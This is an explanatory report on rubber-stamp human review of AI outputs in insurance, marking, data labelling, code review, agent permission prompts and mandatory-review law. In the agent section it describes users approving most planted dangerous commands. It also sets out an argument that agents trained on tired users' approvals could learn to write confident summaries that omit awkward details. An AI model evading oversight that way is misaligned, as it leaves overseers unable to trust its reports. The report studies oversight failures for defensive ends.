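One patient, Nick van Terheyden, did appeal Cigna's denial of a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

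There are no published figures for the share of PxDx denials that were wrong. Many may have been correct under the terms of the patients' plans. Alan Muney, who led the team that created the process, said it allowed Cigna to identify claims it had a right to deny. If the 1.2-second figure is accurate, doctors could not have considered each claim individually, but the figure doesn't measure how many errors they approved.

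Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the process speeds up payment for routine tests and doesn't deny anyone care, because it applies after treatment. InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* quotes Cigna as saying that PxDx is standard in the industry and "not powered by AI or an algorithm". That distinction matters little for sign-off, because doctors were still approving a computer's output in batches.

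Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed their claims for denied benefits but let other parts of the case proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The judge also removed three of the six plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx hadn't evaluated their insurance claims. Courthouse News notes that a ruling at this stage decides only whether a legal claim is plausible.

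The *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides, describes the remaining dispute. The plaintiffs say Cigna breached its duty to act in its members' interests and broke a California law that requires doctors to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. They call the doctors' role "superficial rubber-stamping". Cigna says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant policy and other basic information before signing, and that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate.

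By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and lawyers were still questioning witnesses. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that the two sides keep filing arguments until March 2027 on whether the case can cover other patients. The court had not yet decided whether the doctors' review was adequate.

### Does the time saved go into more cases?

An employer can also assign so much extra work that reviewers lose the checking time AI had freed up. A teacher takes about 25 hours to mark 150 essays without AI, or seven and a half hours if AI drafts the feedback and the teacher checks each draft for three minutes. If the school then assigns 500 essays, the work takes 25 hours again. The teacher can still spend three minutes on each essay, but has no spare time if the AI gets worse or the essays get harder. If the school assigns 1,000 essays, the teacher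 has only 90 seconds for each in the same 25 hours.

Some clinicians expect AI to bring pressure to do more work in the same time. In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) analysed 64 Reddit threads, mainly from nursing and medical communities. In a thread about AI summaries of patient records, one participant predicted that administrators would fill any time saved with more cases. Another expected managers to demand faster work because the AI had done it, although clinicians would still have to check everything.

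These are predictions by a few people, and the researchers present the idea as something to test. In the same thread, a clinician who always read and corrected the AI's summaries estimated that the tool had at least halved the time they took. The clinician used the time saved for work on the ward. Whether saved time leads to a larger caseload therefore depends on the employer as well as the software.

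Larger caseloads also make checking one case more likely to delay another. A two-minute check delays no one when the reviewer has time to spare, but when the reviewer can't finish the queue, it leaves another case waiting, and the delay may harm someone. Skipping checks can then be reasonable for the reviewer, even though the employer chose the caseload poorly.

Atiku and colleagues call it "oversight asymmetry" when someone is responsible for checking an AI's output but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do it properly. For example, a Spanish officer who thinks a risk level is too high isn't authorized to lower it, and a teacher with 1,000 essays doesn't have time to check the feedback on each one properly.

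### How can a school tell which cause is at work?

An approved error looks the same in the records whatever caused it, but a school could use planted errors to compare the explanations. The table shows what it could change and what it would expect to see:

| Cause | Test | Result that would support it | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking isn't worth the reviewer's effort | Make checks quicker, or reward catches | Reviewers check more and catch more | Cheaper checks, or a personal stake in accuracy |
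| Reviewers rely on a good machine | Tell them its true error rate on each type of question | They spend longer on the types it gets wrong | Specific information about its weaknesses |
| Errors are rare | Plant more errors without announcing it | They catch a larger share of equally difficult errors | More frequent errors, with feedback |
| Approving is easier or better rewarded | Ask afterwards which approved outputs they would have changed | They name errors that they had already noticed | Equal effort for both choices, and targets that count accuracy |

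Planting more errors also makes checking more worthwhile and may lower reviewers' trust in the AI, so a higher catch rate wouldn't prove that they had missed errors only because errors were rare. A school could partly separate these effects by telling all reviewers the same error rate and giving them the same reward for each catch.

The wrong remedy can waste effort or do harm. Training in how AI fails wouldn't help a clerk who has noticed a mistake but fears a supervisor's reaction, and a simpler rejection form wouldn't help a radiologist who never saw the cancer. Dell'Acqua suggests that a lower-quality AI might sometimes keep people more attentive, but it would also give them more errors to catch. In the recruitment experiment, people with the weaker AI spent 60% longer on each application but made about the same share of correct decisions.

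## Does the same happen with AI labels, code and agent actions?

People who check AI labels, code and agent actions also approve many errors. AI developers rely on human sign-off to build and test their models, programmers to decide what goes into their software, and users of AI agents to control what the agents do on their computers. The research on agents also includes a test of how many planted errors people catch after approving different numbers of outputs, which the research on marking lacks.

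### What happens when a model labels first?

Developers need labelled examples to train and test a model. A label might record that a message is abusive, or that a quotation is about housing. Labelling by hand is slow, so many projects use pre-annotation, in which a model labels each item and a person (an annotator) then confirms or corrects the label.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this on 200 excerpts from group conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Five paid online workers read each excerpt and chose from 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". A label counted if at least three of the five chose it. Some workers labeled the excerpts unaided, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, now an old model.

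Workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked when they did not see its suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they did, depending on how the screen presented them. All five workers agreed with GPT-4 on 8% of its labels when they worked unaided, and on 38% when the software had already highlighted GPT-4's choices.

The workers seem to have read the text and still shifted their answers toward the AI's, as markers do when they can see the AI's mark. They failed comprehension questions about as often with suggestions as without, and they took longer on each excerpt, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions.

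That doesn't prove the labels got worse, since the task was subjective and GPT-4 may have pointed out themes that people had overlooked. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what a text reveals about its speaker, a model correctly linked the remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!" to vegetarianism after human annotators had missed the connection. But GPT-4's suggestions changed what a researcher would conclude from the New York conversations. The label for basing vaccine decisions on data applied to four excerpts when people worked unaided and to 19 when they saw the suggestions.

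Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task with known answers. They had 2,784 people check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had actually written the figures themselves, and had planted several types of error:

| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Mistyped number | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
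| Number that broke the task's rules | 31% |

The table and the rules were on the screen each time, so everyone had what they needed to catch every error. They could spot a mistyped number by glancing at the table, but to catch the last type of error they had to understand the rules, for example that a figure must cover the whole company. Checking an essay mark is more like catching that last type, because the teacher has to apply a rubric. Teachers should do better than 31%, though, since they know their rubric and these workers had only just learned the rules.

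The experiment also tested two of the explanations for why people approve errors. Half of the participants had to enter a correction whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so they missed more errors, but their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66% for the others). A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence.

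People with a more negative view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Each person checked only ten figures, so the experiment can't show whether the sceptics would have stayed alert through hundreds.

### Why does the model then look better than it is?

Testing a model against reviewed labels overrates it because the errors people let through count as right answers. The same happens when a school's AI is tested against marks that teachers have approved. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 using F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that people also chose with the share of people's labels that the model found. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same in both tests.

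This can lead a developer to pick the wrong model. Suppose the developer wants to compare two models on 100 messages, each either abusive or not. Model A labels 70 correctly and model B labels 80 correctly. To save time, the developer has annotators review A's labels instead of labelling the messages from scratch. They correct ten of A's 30 errors and approve the other 20.

Model A now matches 90 of the 100 final labels. If model B's errors are spread evenly, B matches 64 of the 80 correct labels. On the 20 messages with wrong labels, B gives the right answer 16 times, and the test counts each of those answers as a mistake. B matches the other four wrong labels because it makes the same errors as A.

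| Model | True accuracy | Accuracy against the reviewed labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 90% |
| B | 80% | 68% |

Model A's measured accuracy is its acceptance rate, so a developer who tests a model against its own reviewed labels measures only how often people approved those labels.

A second model isn't a reliable substitute for independent labels. GPT-4 and Meta's Llama agreed with each other more closely (an F1 of 0.62) than either did with the unaided workers. The two models may interpret the labels in a similar way that differs from most people's, much as the models that marked psychology assignments often made the same mistakes.

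### Do AI critiques help people find faults?

Developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Long answers can be hard to rate, so a developer can have another model critique them first. A good critique gives the rater a specific claim to check, such as "this function fails if the list is empty", but a bad one can make the rater look for a fault that doesn't exist or distract them from a real one.

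In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer false ones.

Later evidence from software teams covers workload but not how many faults people found. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before merging it into the main version of the program. AI reviewers now comment on many pull requests. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after open-source projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests.

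*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people, 82% of whom had used AI to review code. The results didn't support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up with AI-written code. People with the most to review may also be the most likely to turn to AI, so the survey can't show that AI reviewers don't help. But someone also has to check each AI comment. One participant sometimes checked a comment by going to the line of code it was attached to. This is safer than judging the comment by how convincing it sounds, just as transcriptionists did well when they had a recording to check against.

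### Does human review keep up with AI-written code?

At one company that adopted AI heavily, human review became thinner as the amount of code grew. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a business-software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The company had almost reached it by April 2026, when it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

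Each reviewer was then handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. AI-written changes took about 20% longer between the first human review and merging, but that includes waiting time, so it doesn't mean that people spent longer reading. A reviewer with twice as long a queue could cause the delay even while reading each change faster.

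The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, as did later fixes, which is evidence that the thinner review did little harm. Automated reviewers may have caught what people missed, or the code may have improved. But because there were nearly twice as many changes, developers still undid nearly twice as many, and these figures exclude errors nobody has noticed yet.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the number of human review comments per thousand lines of public AI research code also fell between early 2024 and mid-2026. It fell even for pull requests with no trace of AI, so greater trust in AI-written code doesn't fully explain the drop. Reviewers may have had less time for everything, or some of that code may have been AI-written without leaving a trace.

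Two other studies found that pull requests often have no recorded review by a second person. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that agent-written pull requests were slightly more likely than human-written ones to get a review, but 58% of those reviewed had only AI agents as reviewers.

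People took part in 42% of the reviews of agent-written pull requests, not far below the 47% for human-written ones. A missing comment doesn't prove that nobody looked, since a programmer can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting.

### How closely do people check what an agent asks to do?

AI agents carry out tasks in several steps, such as editing files and running commands, and many ask the user for permission before certain steps. Approving a harmful step can be worse than approving a bad comment on an essay, because a command can delete files or send out private data as soon as the user approves it.

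Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users aren't checking. They do reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before it starts work. A plan may be easier to judge because users know what they want done, whereas a technical command can be hard to understand even when they read it.

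Anthropic also reports a test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands planted early in a session and about 5% of those planted after 50 or more requests.

This is the most direct evidence that people catch a smaller share of errors as approvals pile up. But testers who had seen more requests had also worked longer and seen a longer run of safe commands, so the cause is unclear. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared, so those testers may also have been doing different tasks or working faster. Testers were already approving five out of six dangerous commands early in a session.

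The testers also had less at stake than ordinary users, because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the test to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check, which became the default for many users in August 2026.

People did much better in another experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent that handled tasks such as email and payments. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven.

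Several differences could explain why they caught so much more than Anthropic's testers. More than a third of the actions were bad, the requests described the consequences in plain language, and supervising was their only task. The testers were busy coding and each saw only one planted command, and people miss more errors when errors are rare.

Fewer requests didn't lead to better checking, however. Another group in Yan's experiment first set rules for what the agent could do, such as whether it could spend money. They then saw about 11 requests instead of 18, but still approved about 60% of the unwanted actions. They had mostly chosen to have the agent ask them each time, and then said yes. Cutting the number of requests is therefore not enough. The groups also differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that extra requests help.

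Developers who review AI-written code carefully don't necessarily review agent actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

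Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

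### Do experienced users stop checking or check differently?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because agents erode the skills people need to supervise them. To judge one request properly, a user has to follow the agent's plan, remember what it has already done and foresee what the next step could break. An agent produces this information faster than most people can absorb it, so users rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. They also get less practice at the work itself, which leaves them least prepared to step in when something unusual goes wrong.

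They also describe how the agent could make this worse. Developers may treat users' approvals as labels for good work and train the next version of the agent on them. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the next version may learn to write confident summaries that leave out the awkward details, and those summaries would get even less scrutiny.

Their paper is an argument built on earlier research and presents no new data. Anthropic's test supports part of that argument, since attention seems to fade within a session, but it doesn't show a lasting loss of skill. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 34% of software practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 21% said they approved them by default. Those answers are also about habits, and people who have stopped reading requests may still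 be able to judge them well.

The opposing view is that experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong, instead of approving each step. The main evidence is an Anthropic study of Claude Code. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), as users gain experience, the share of sessions in which they let the agent run without asking for approval rises from about 20% to more than 40%, and the share of turns in which they interrupt it rises from 5% to 9%. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary.

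This could be a sensible use of attention, since a person who watches for trouble can ignore routine requests, and reading 100 of them may leave little attention for the one that matters. The change may also be partly due to settings. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reposted by The Greek Courier, notes that Claude Code originally required approval of every action by default. New users may not have changed this setting yet.

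But more interruptions don't necessarily mean more oversight. Users who have turned off permission requests can object only by interrupting, so some of the rise may come from objections they would otherwise have made by rejecting a request.

People interrupt agents mostly to get the task done properly. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also approved more actions without close review when the agent asked for approval. They were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could access.

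Fewer interventions can also be appropriate if the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. These figures don't show whether the remaining interventions came at the right moments.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that authorising an agent's actions demands much more attention than judging a search engine's results. This is their reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They also doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, because people rarely study them closely.

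Stepping in when needed works best if the user can see the problem in time and undo the damage. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but can't take back private data after an agent has sent it to someone else. A teacher could likewise send AI comments on practice essays straight to students and correct the bad ones later. That would be much riskier with final exam marks, because a student may lose a university place before anyone notices the mistake.

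## What do mandatory-review rules require?

A mandatory-review rule is a law, regulation or policy that requires a person to review an AI output before it takes effect. The main rules that could apply to marks, hiring and similar decisions call for a competent reviewer who can change the result. They don't set a minimum time per item or require anyone to measure how many of the AI's errors reviewers catch. A law can set a minimum time, as the US does in effect by limiting how many cervical smears one person may examine in a day. Some of the main rules aren't strictly mandatory-review rules, because they ban a use of AI outright or let an organisation skip the review if it offers other protections.

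### Can software be the only marker?

In England, AI can't be the only marker of a regulated qualification. The exams regulator, Ofqual, told exam boards this in September 2023, according to *Exams*, a guide to Ofqual's plans by the education magazine Tes. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) confirms the position and gives the main reason, which is that marking decisions need human judgement. The ban doesn't cover all computer marking. In an earlier policy paper, Ofqual treats software that applies a marking grid set by human experts as non-AI.

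The rule that AI can't be the sole marker rests partly on Ofqual's definition of an assessor. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from the exam board Gateway Qualifications, quotes that definition, which describes a "person who undertakes marking or the review of marking" and who uses criteria to judge what the learner has achieved. Gateway applies the rule both to work it marks and to work that schools and colleges mark themselves.

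A teacher who signs off AI marks is reviewing marking, so under this definition they should judge the work against the criteria. Approving the marks unread wouldn't qualify, but it is less clear whether a brief look would. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the regulator, Williamson (2026) writes that using AI as the sole "or primary" marker would break the current rules. If the AI proposes every mark and a teacher changes two in 150, the AI looks very much like the primary marker. However, Ofqual's own statement of the rule bans AI only as the "sole mechanism", and Williamson describes how much human involvement is enough as "a key regulatory question".

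Williamson describes several arrangements a future rule might allow. People could mark every answer a second time, or only some of them, or experts could monitor the statistics for signs of software errors. The paper cites researchers who think a person should verify every automated score, even though this would remove much of the time saving. Ofqual hasn't yet decided how to balance human checking against the time saved.

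New York City's public schools have a simpler rule. Their March guidance (New York City Public Schools, 2026) prohibits using AI in grading, discipline and other key decisions about students, according to Government Technology's *NYC Schools Prohibit AI for Grading, Discipline, IEPs*. Education Week (2026) describes the rule as an instruction not to use AI to determine a student's grade, and reports that the guidelines for teachers were unchanged in September. The policy the mayor announced that month mainly limits students' own use of AI, for example through a one-year moratorium up to eighth grade (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026).

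The two descriptions of the grading rule differ slightly. A teacher who decides on a mark alone and then uses an AI to word the comment has used AI while grading, but hasn't let it determine the grade. A teacher who accepts the AI's mark without checking it breaks the rule under either description. A ban avoids having to tell real review from rubber-stamping, but it is hard to enforce because a finished mark looks the same whether or not an AI suggested it.

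Texas doesn't require a person to review each mark. But because people score some of the answers independently, the state knows much more about how often its scoring software disagrees with people than a school would if it only logged its teachers' approvals.

### When does a signature count under European law?

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

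The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation could have somebody click "approve" and then call the decision human. Europe's data protection authorities tried to close it in 2017 with guidelines that require meaningful human involvement rather than a token review. Article 22 therefore still applies when a reviewer approves every score by default.

In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, an AI's mark might count as the decision if a school nearly always adopts it, even though a teacher enters the final mark. This is a guess, since the court was ruling on credit scores, but if it is right, how often teachers accept the AI's marks would be legally important.

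The largest penalty so far under this article concerned decisions that nobody reviewed. In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824.99 million for deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, refers to the "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews. If an employee had approved each deactivation in two seconds, the regulator would have had to prove that the approvals involved no real review, which is harder.

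The Dutch authority has also published guidance requiring reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't take into account, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Privacy-Web, a Dutch privacy site, reports the authority's view that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome. This is one of the few places where official guidance recognises workload as part of the problem, but a warning is much weaker than a limit on cases per day.

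### Why did the UK stop restricting most automated decisions?

The UK, by contrast, has allowed most significant automated decisions since 5 February 2026, as long as the organisation provides safeguards. These include telling people about the decision, letting them contest it and letting them get a person to intervene. The limits are tighter if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The new law defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", which covers rubber-stamping.

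Under UK law, a school must therefore choose between having a teacher actually review each mark and openly automating the decision with safeguards. It can't lawfully approve significant decisions unread and treat them as human ones.

ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator's draft guidance on automated decision-making, gives the fullest test of any rule here. The reviewer should:

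- assess the decision while there is still time to change it
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The test applies to every decision, and the organisation should record how the person was involved. The guidance lists "awarding grades" among the things that may significantly affect someone. A final exam mark could easily have that effect, but a comment on a practice essay probably wouldn't.

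Suppose a teacher carefully reads the 30 essays nearest a grade boundary and approves the marks on the other 120 essays without reading them. If the marks are significant, those 120 decisions are solely automated. The draft guidance explicitly rejects ad hoc spot checks as a solution, because the unchecked decisions still have no meaningful human involvement.

This is sensible for the individual student, but it can favor cursory review over careful sampling. A school that independently re-marks a random tenth of the essays can estimate the AI's error rate, but must treat the other nine tenths as automated. If teachers instead spend 20 seconds on every essay, the school learns almost nothing about the AI but can claim that a person reviewed every mark. That claim should fail, but a regulator would have to look beyond the approval log to see why.

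The ICO's work on recruitment suggests that such claims are common. Most of the employers it spoke to believed that their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates. The ICO found that employers couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. Managers were unlikely to look at low scorers' answers. In the ICO's example of the manager who glances at red-rated applications, the manager had been trained to review them all but didn't follow that procedure in practice.

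A draft impact assessment from May (ICO, 2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions might help, but the final version is still forthcoming, according to *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), published on 13 November.

### Is it enough to warn people about automation bias?

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. It classes AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, including those whose results guide a student's further learning, so the rules cover more than final exams. The duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment this year moved the date to 2 December 2027.

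Article 14 mainly puts duties on the company that provides the system. The company must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a school, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

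On the evidence so far, awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy for it. Scepticism didn't protect the Greek teachers from the influence of a harsh AI mark, nor did training protect the physicians in the ChatGPT trial from wrong advice. Neither study tested a specific warning about automation bias, so a good one may help a little, but it wouldn't give teachers more time to read. "Support" in the Act could reasonably include enough time, although the Act doesn't specify this.

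The Act also doesn't require a person to check each output of a marking system. It requires such checks only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. An organisation generally can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The EU thought the stakes there were high enough to require separate human checks, but chose not to require them for exam marks.

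The EU AI Act requires providers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is. That figure doesn't measure how well people review the system's output, so it would be the same whether a school's reviewers were careful or careless. A regulator could argue that a system isn't "effectively overseen" unless somebody has tested the overseers, but the Act doesn't specify such a test.

The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, writes that simply adding a human to the process doesn't guarantee the result. The Dutch Data Protection Authority goes further in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), using Article 14 of the AI Act to help interpret what the GDPR means by meaningful intervention. The two laws may therefore end up with a similar standard, even though the GDPR regulates the decision and the AI Act regulates the system.

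### What did California take out of its bill?

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, applies from 1 July 2027 to software that employers use to discipline or dismiss staff. Employers include school districts, so the law could protect a teacher whose school uses software to rate staff, but it does not cover how that teacher marks essays.

An employer may not rely solely on the software. If it relies "primarily" on the software, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision, according to the law's text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). The reviewer can use other information, such as personnel files or witness interviews, but can also use the data that went into the software's output. If the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for the decision.

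An earlier version of the bill included a duty to conduct "an independent investigation" and compile supporting information, according to a June 2026 committee analysis from the California Legislature. The final law omits those words, which matters when the software's data is misleading. If warehouse software reports that a worker was idle for 40 minutes when the worker's scanner was in fact broken, a reviewer who checks only the software's data will find a 40-minute gap and may conclude that it corroborates the output. Speaking to the shift supervisor would reveal the broken scanner.

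Checking the software's data can help reviewers catch some errors. Hotline staff in Allegheny County seem to have caught many wrong scores because they could open the records the tool was supposed to use. Such checks can show that the software misread good data, but not that the data were wrong to begin with. Reviewers required to "corroborate" a result may also look for support instead of mistakes.

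Lawmakers also removed a provision letting workers sue employers themselves, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and an employer that used such software has to prove that it followed the rules or didn't primarily rely on the software. This burden of proof helps the employee, who can't see how the decision was made. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. A ten-hour investigation by a manager who costs $60 an hour would cost $600, so the penalty alone gives an employer little reason to investigate properly, even if the state caught every violation. Courts can also order other relief, including punitive damages, so the employer risks more than the civil penalty.

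California's privacy rules on automated decisions start earlier, on 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. The state's privacy agency (CPPA) confirms in *FSOR Appendix B*, its replies to public comments, that the rules apply when a business uses technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making for a significant decision. Under the test for human involvement, as quoted in the National Law Review, the person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

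This test is stricter than SB 947 about what the reviewer looks at, because the reviewer must consider other relevant information as well as the software's output. A business that passes the test falls outside the rules and avoids the compliance work. Another article in the National Law Review calls this the "human involvement" exception and predicts that relatively senior people will do the reviewing. They are likely to have the authority but may have the least time to review.

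The exception and the UK law both give a business a reason to claim that its reviewers really review. A regulator with only the approval log can't easily tell whether the claim is true. If the regulator also knew the error rate, it could often disprove a false claim, because the error rate and the acceptance rate together limit how high the catch rate can be. None of these rules requires the business to measure the error rate for that purpose.

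### Do these rules make bad systems look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a US researcher on government algorithms, examined 41 policies that require a person to oversee these tools. He argues that people can't provide the oversight the policies require, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. The policies still reassure the public, he argues, so agencies can adopt tools that they would otherwise have had trouble defending. He adds that when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the decision.

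This could lead to more errors. For example, a school might reject an AI marker with a 5% error rate because no teacher would check its marks, then buy one with a 10% error rate because teachers will sign off every mark. If the teachers catch a third of the errors, as the physicians did with drafted replies to patients, 6.7% of the final marks will be wrong. That is a third more errors than the rejected system would have produced, even though the reviewed system looks safer.

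The empirical part of the argument is a bit too broad, because people can catch most errors if they have time and an independent source to check the output against, as the medical transcriptionists did with their recordings. But review rules seldom guarantee those conditions, so Green's criticism holds for most of the rules above as they stand.

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports him on discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some got recommendations from an AI that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, and their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias,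 but the professionals' own biases still affected them. In interviews afterwards, participants prioritized their company's interests over fairness, and the researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override the AI.

That result is not so surprising, because discrimination is hard to see one case at a time. Suppose an AI gives one group of students three marks too few out of 100. If the AI's marks typically differ from a good marker's by six, a shortfall of three on a single essay looks like ordinary disagreement. But if humans also independently marked 100 essays from each group, chance alone would rarely make the average difference between AI and human marks vary by more than 1.7 marks between the groups, so a gap of three would be noticeable. A fairly small statistical check would therefore reveal this error, while requiring even a conscientious teacher to sign every essay would not.

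Green would instead put the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then get to review and approve that justification. Under the same rule, a school would have to test whether teachers catch the AI's errors before relying on them to do so. Such tests cost money, and a small school probably couldn't run one alone.

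One good reply to Green is that sign-off keeps a person answerable, even if the reviewer catches few errors. A parent can ask the teacher why an essay got a 12, and a teacher who expects the question has a reason to check the mark. But this only works if the teacher had the time and power to give a different mark. Otherwise the teacher takes the blame for a decision made by the school and its software, which is part of Green's complaint.

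Appeals are another reason to keep people involved. Students in England can challenge a mark and have it reviewed. Sir Ian Bauckham, who heads Ofqual, told MPs that this system would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). Ofqual adds that an AI's explanation for a mark may be unreliable or missing. These are strong reasons to have people who can mark an essay properly and explain the result, but weaker reasons to have someone approve every mark in advance, since the UK's safeguards also provide for human intervention after an automated decision. Appeals also help only those who make them, and Cigna expected just 5% of patients to appeal a denial.

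The best reply is that reviewers may have local information the software lacks. A teacher may know that the exam paper had a misprint, or that a pupil's strange example comes from last week's lesson. The hotline staff had heard the caller. Better software would still lack this information unless somebody entered it. Review can therefore be worthwhile even if it catches only a small share of errors, provided the errors are serious.

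These replies justify keeping a person in the process, but they don't justify using that person's approval as evidence that the system is safe. That would require measurements of the result, which are missing from the last column of this table. The table compares the rules on four questions: who reviews, what they must see, what authority and time they get, and whether anyone measures the result.

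| Rule | Who reviews? | What must they see? | What authority and time do they get? | Must anyone measure the catch rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
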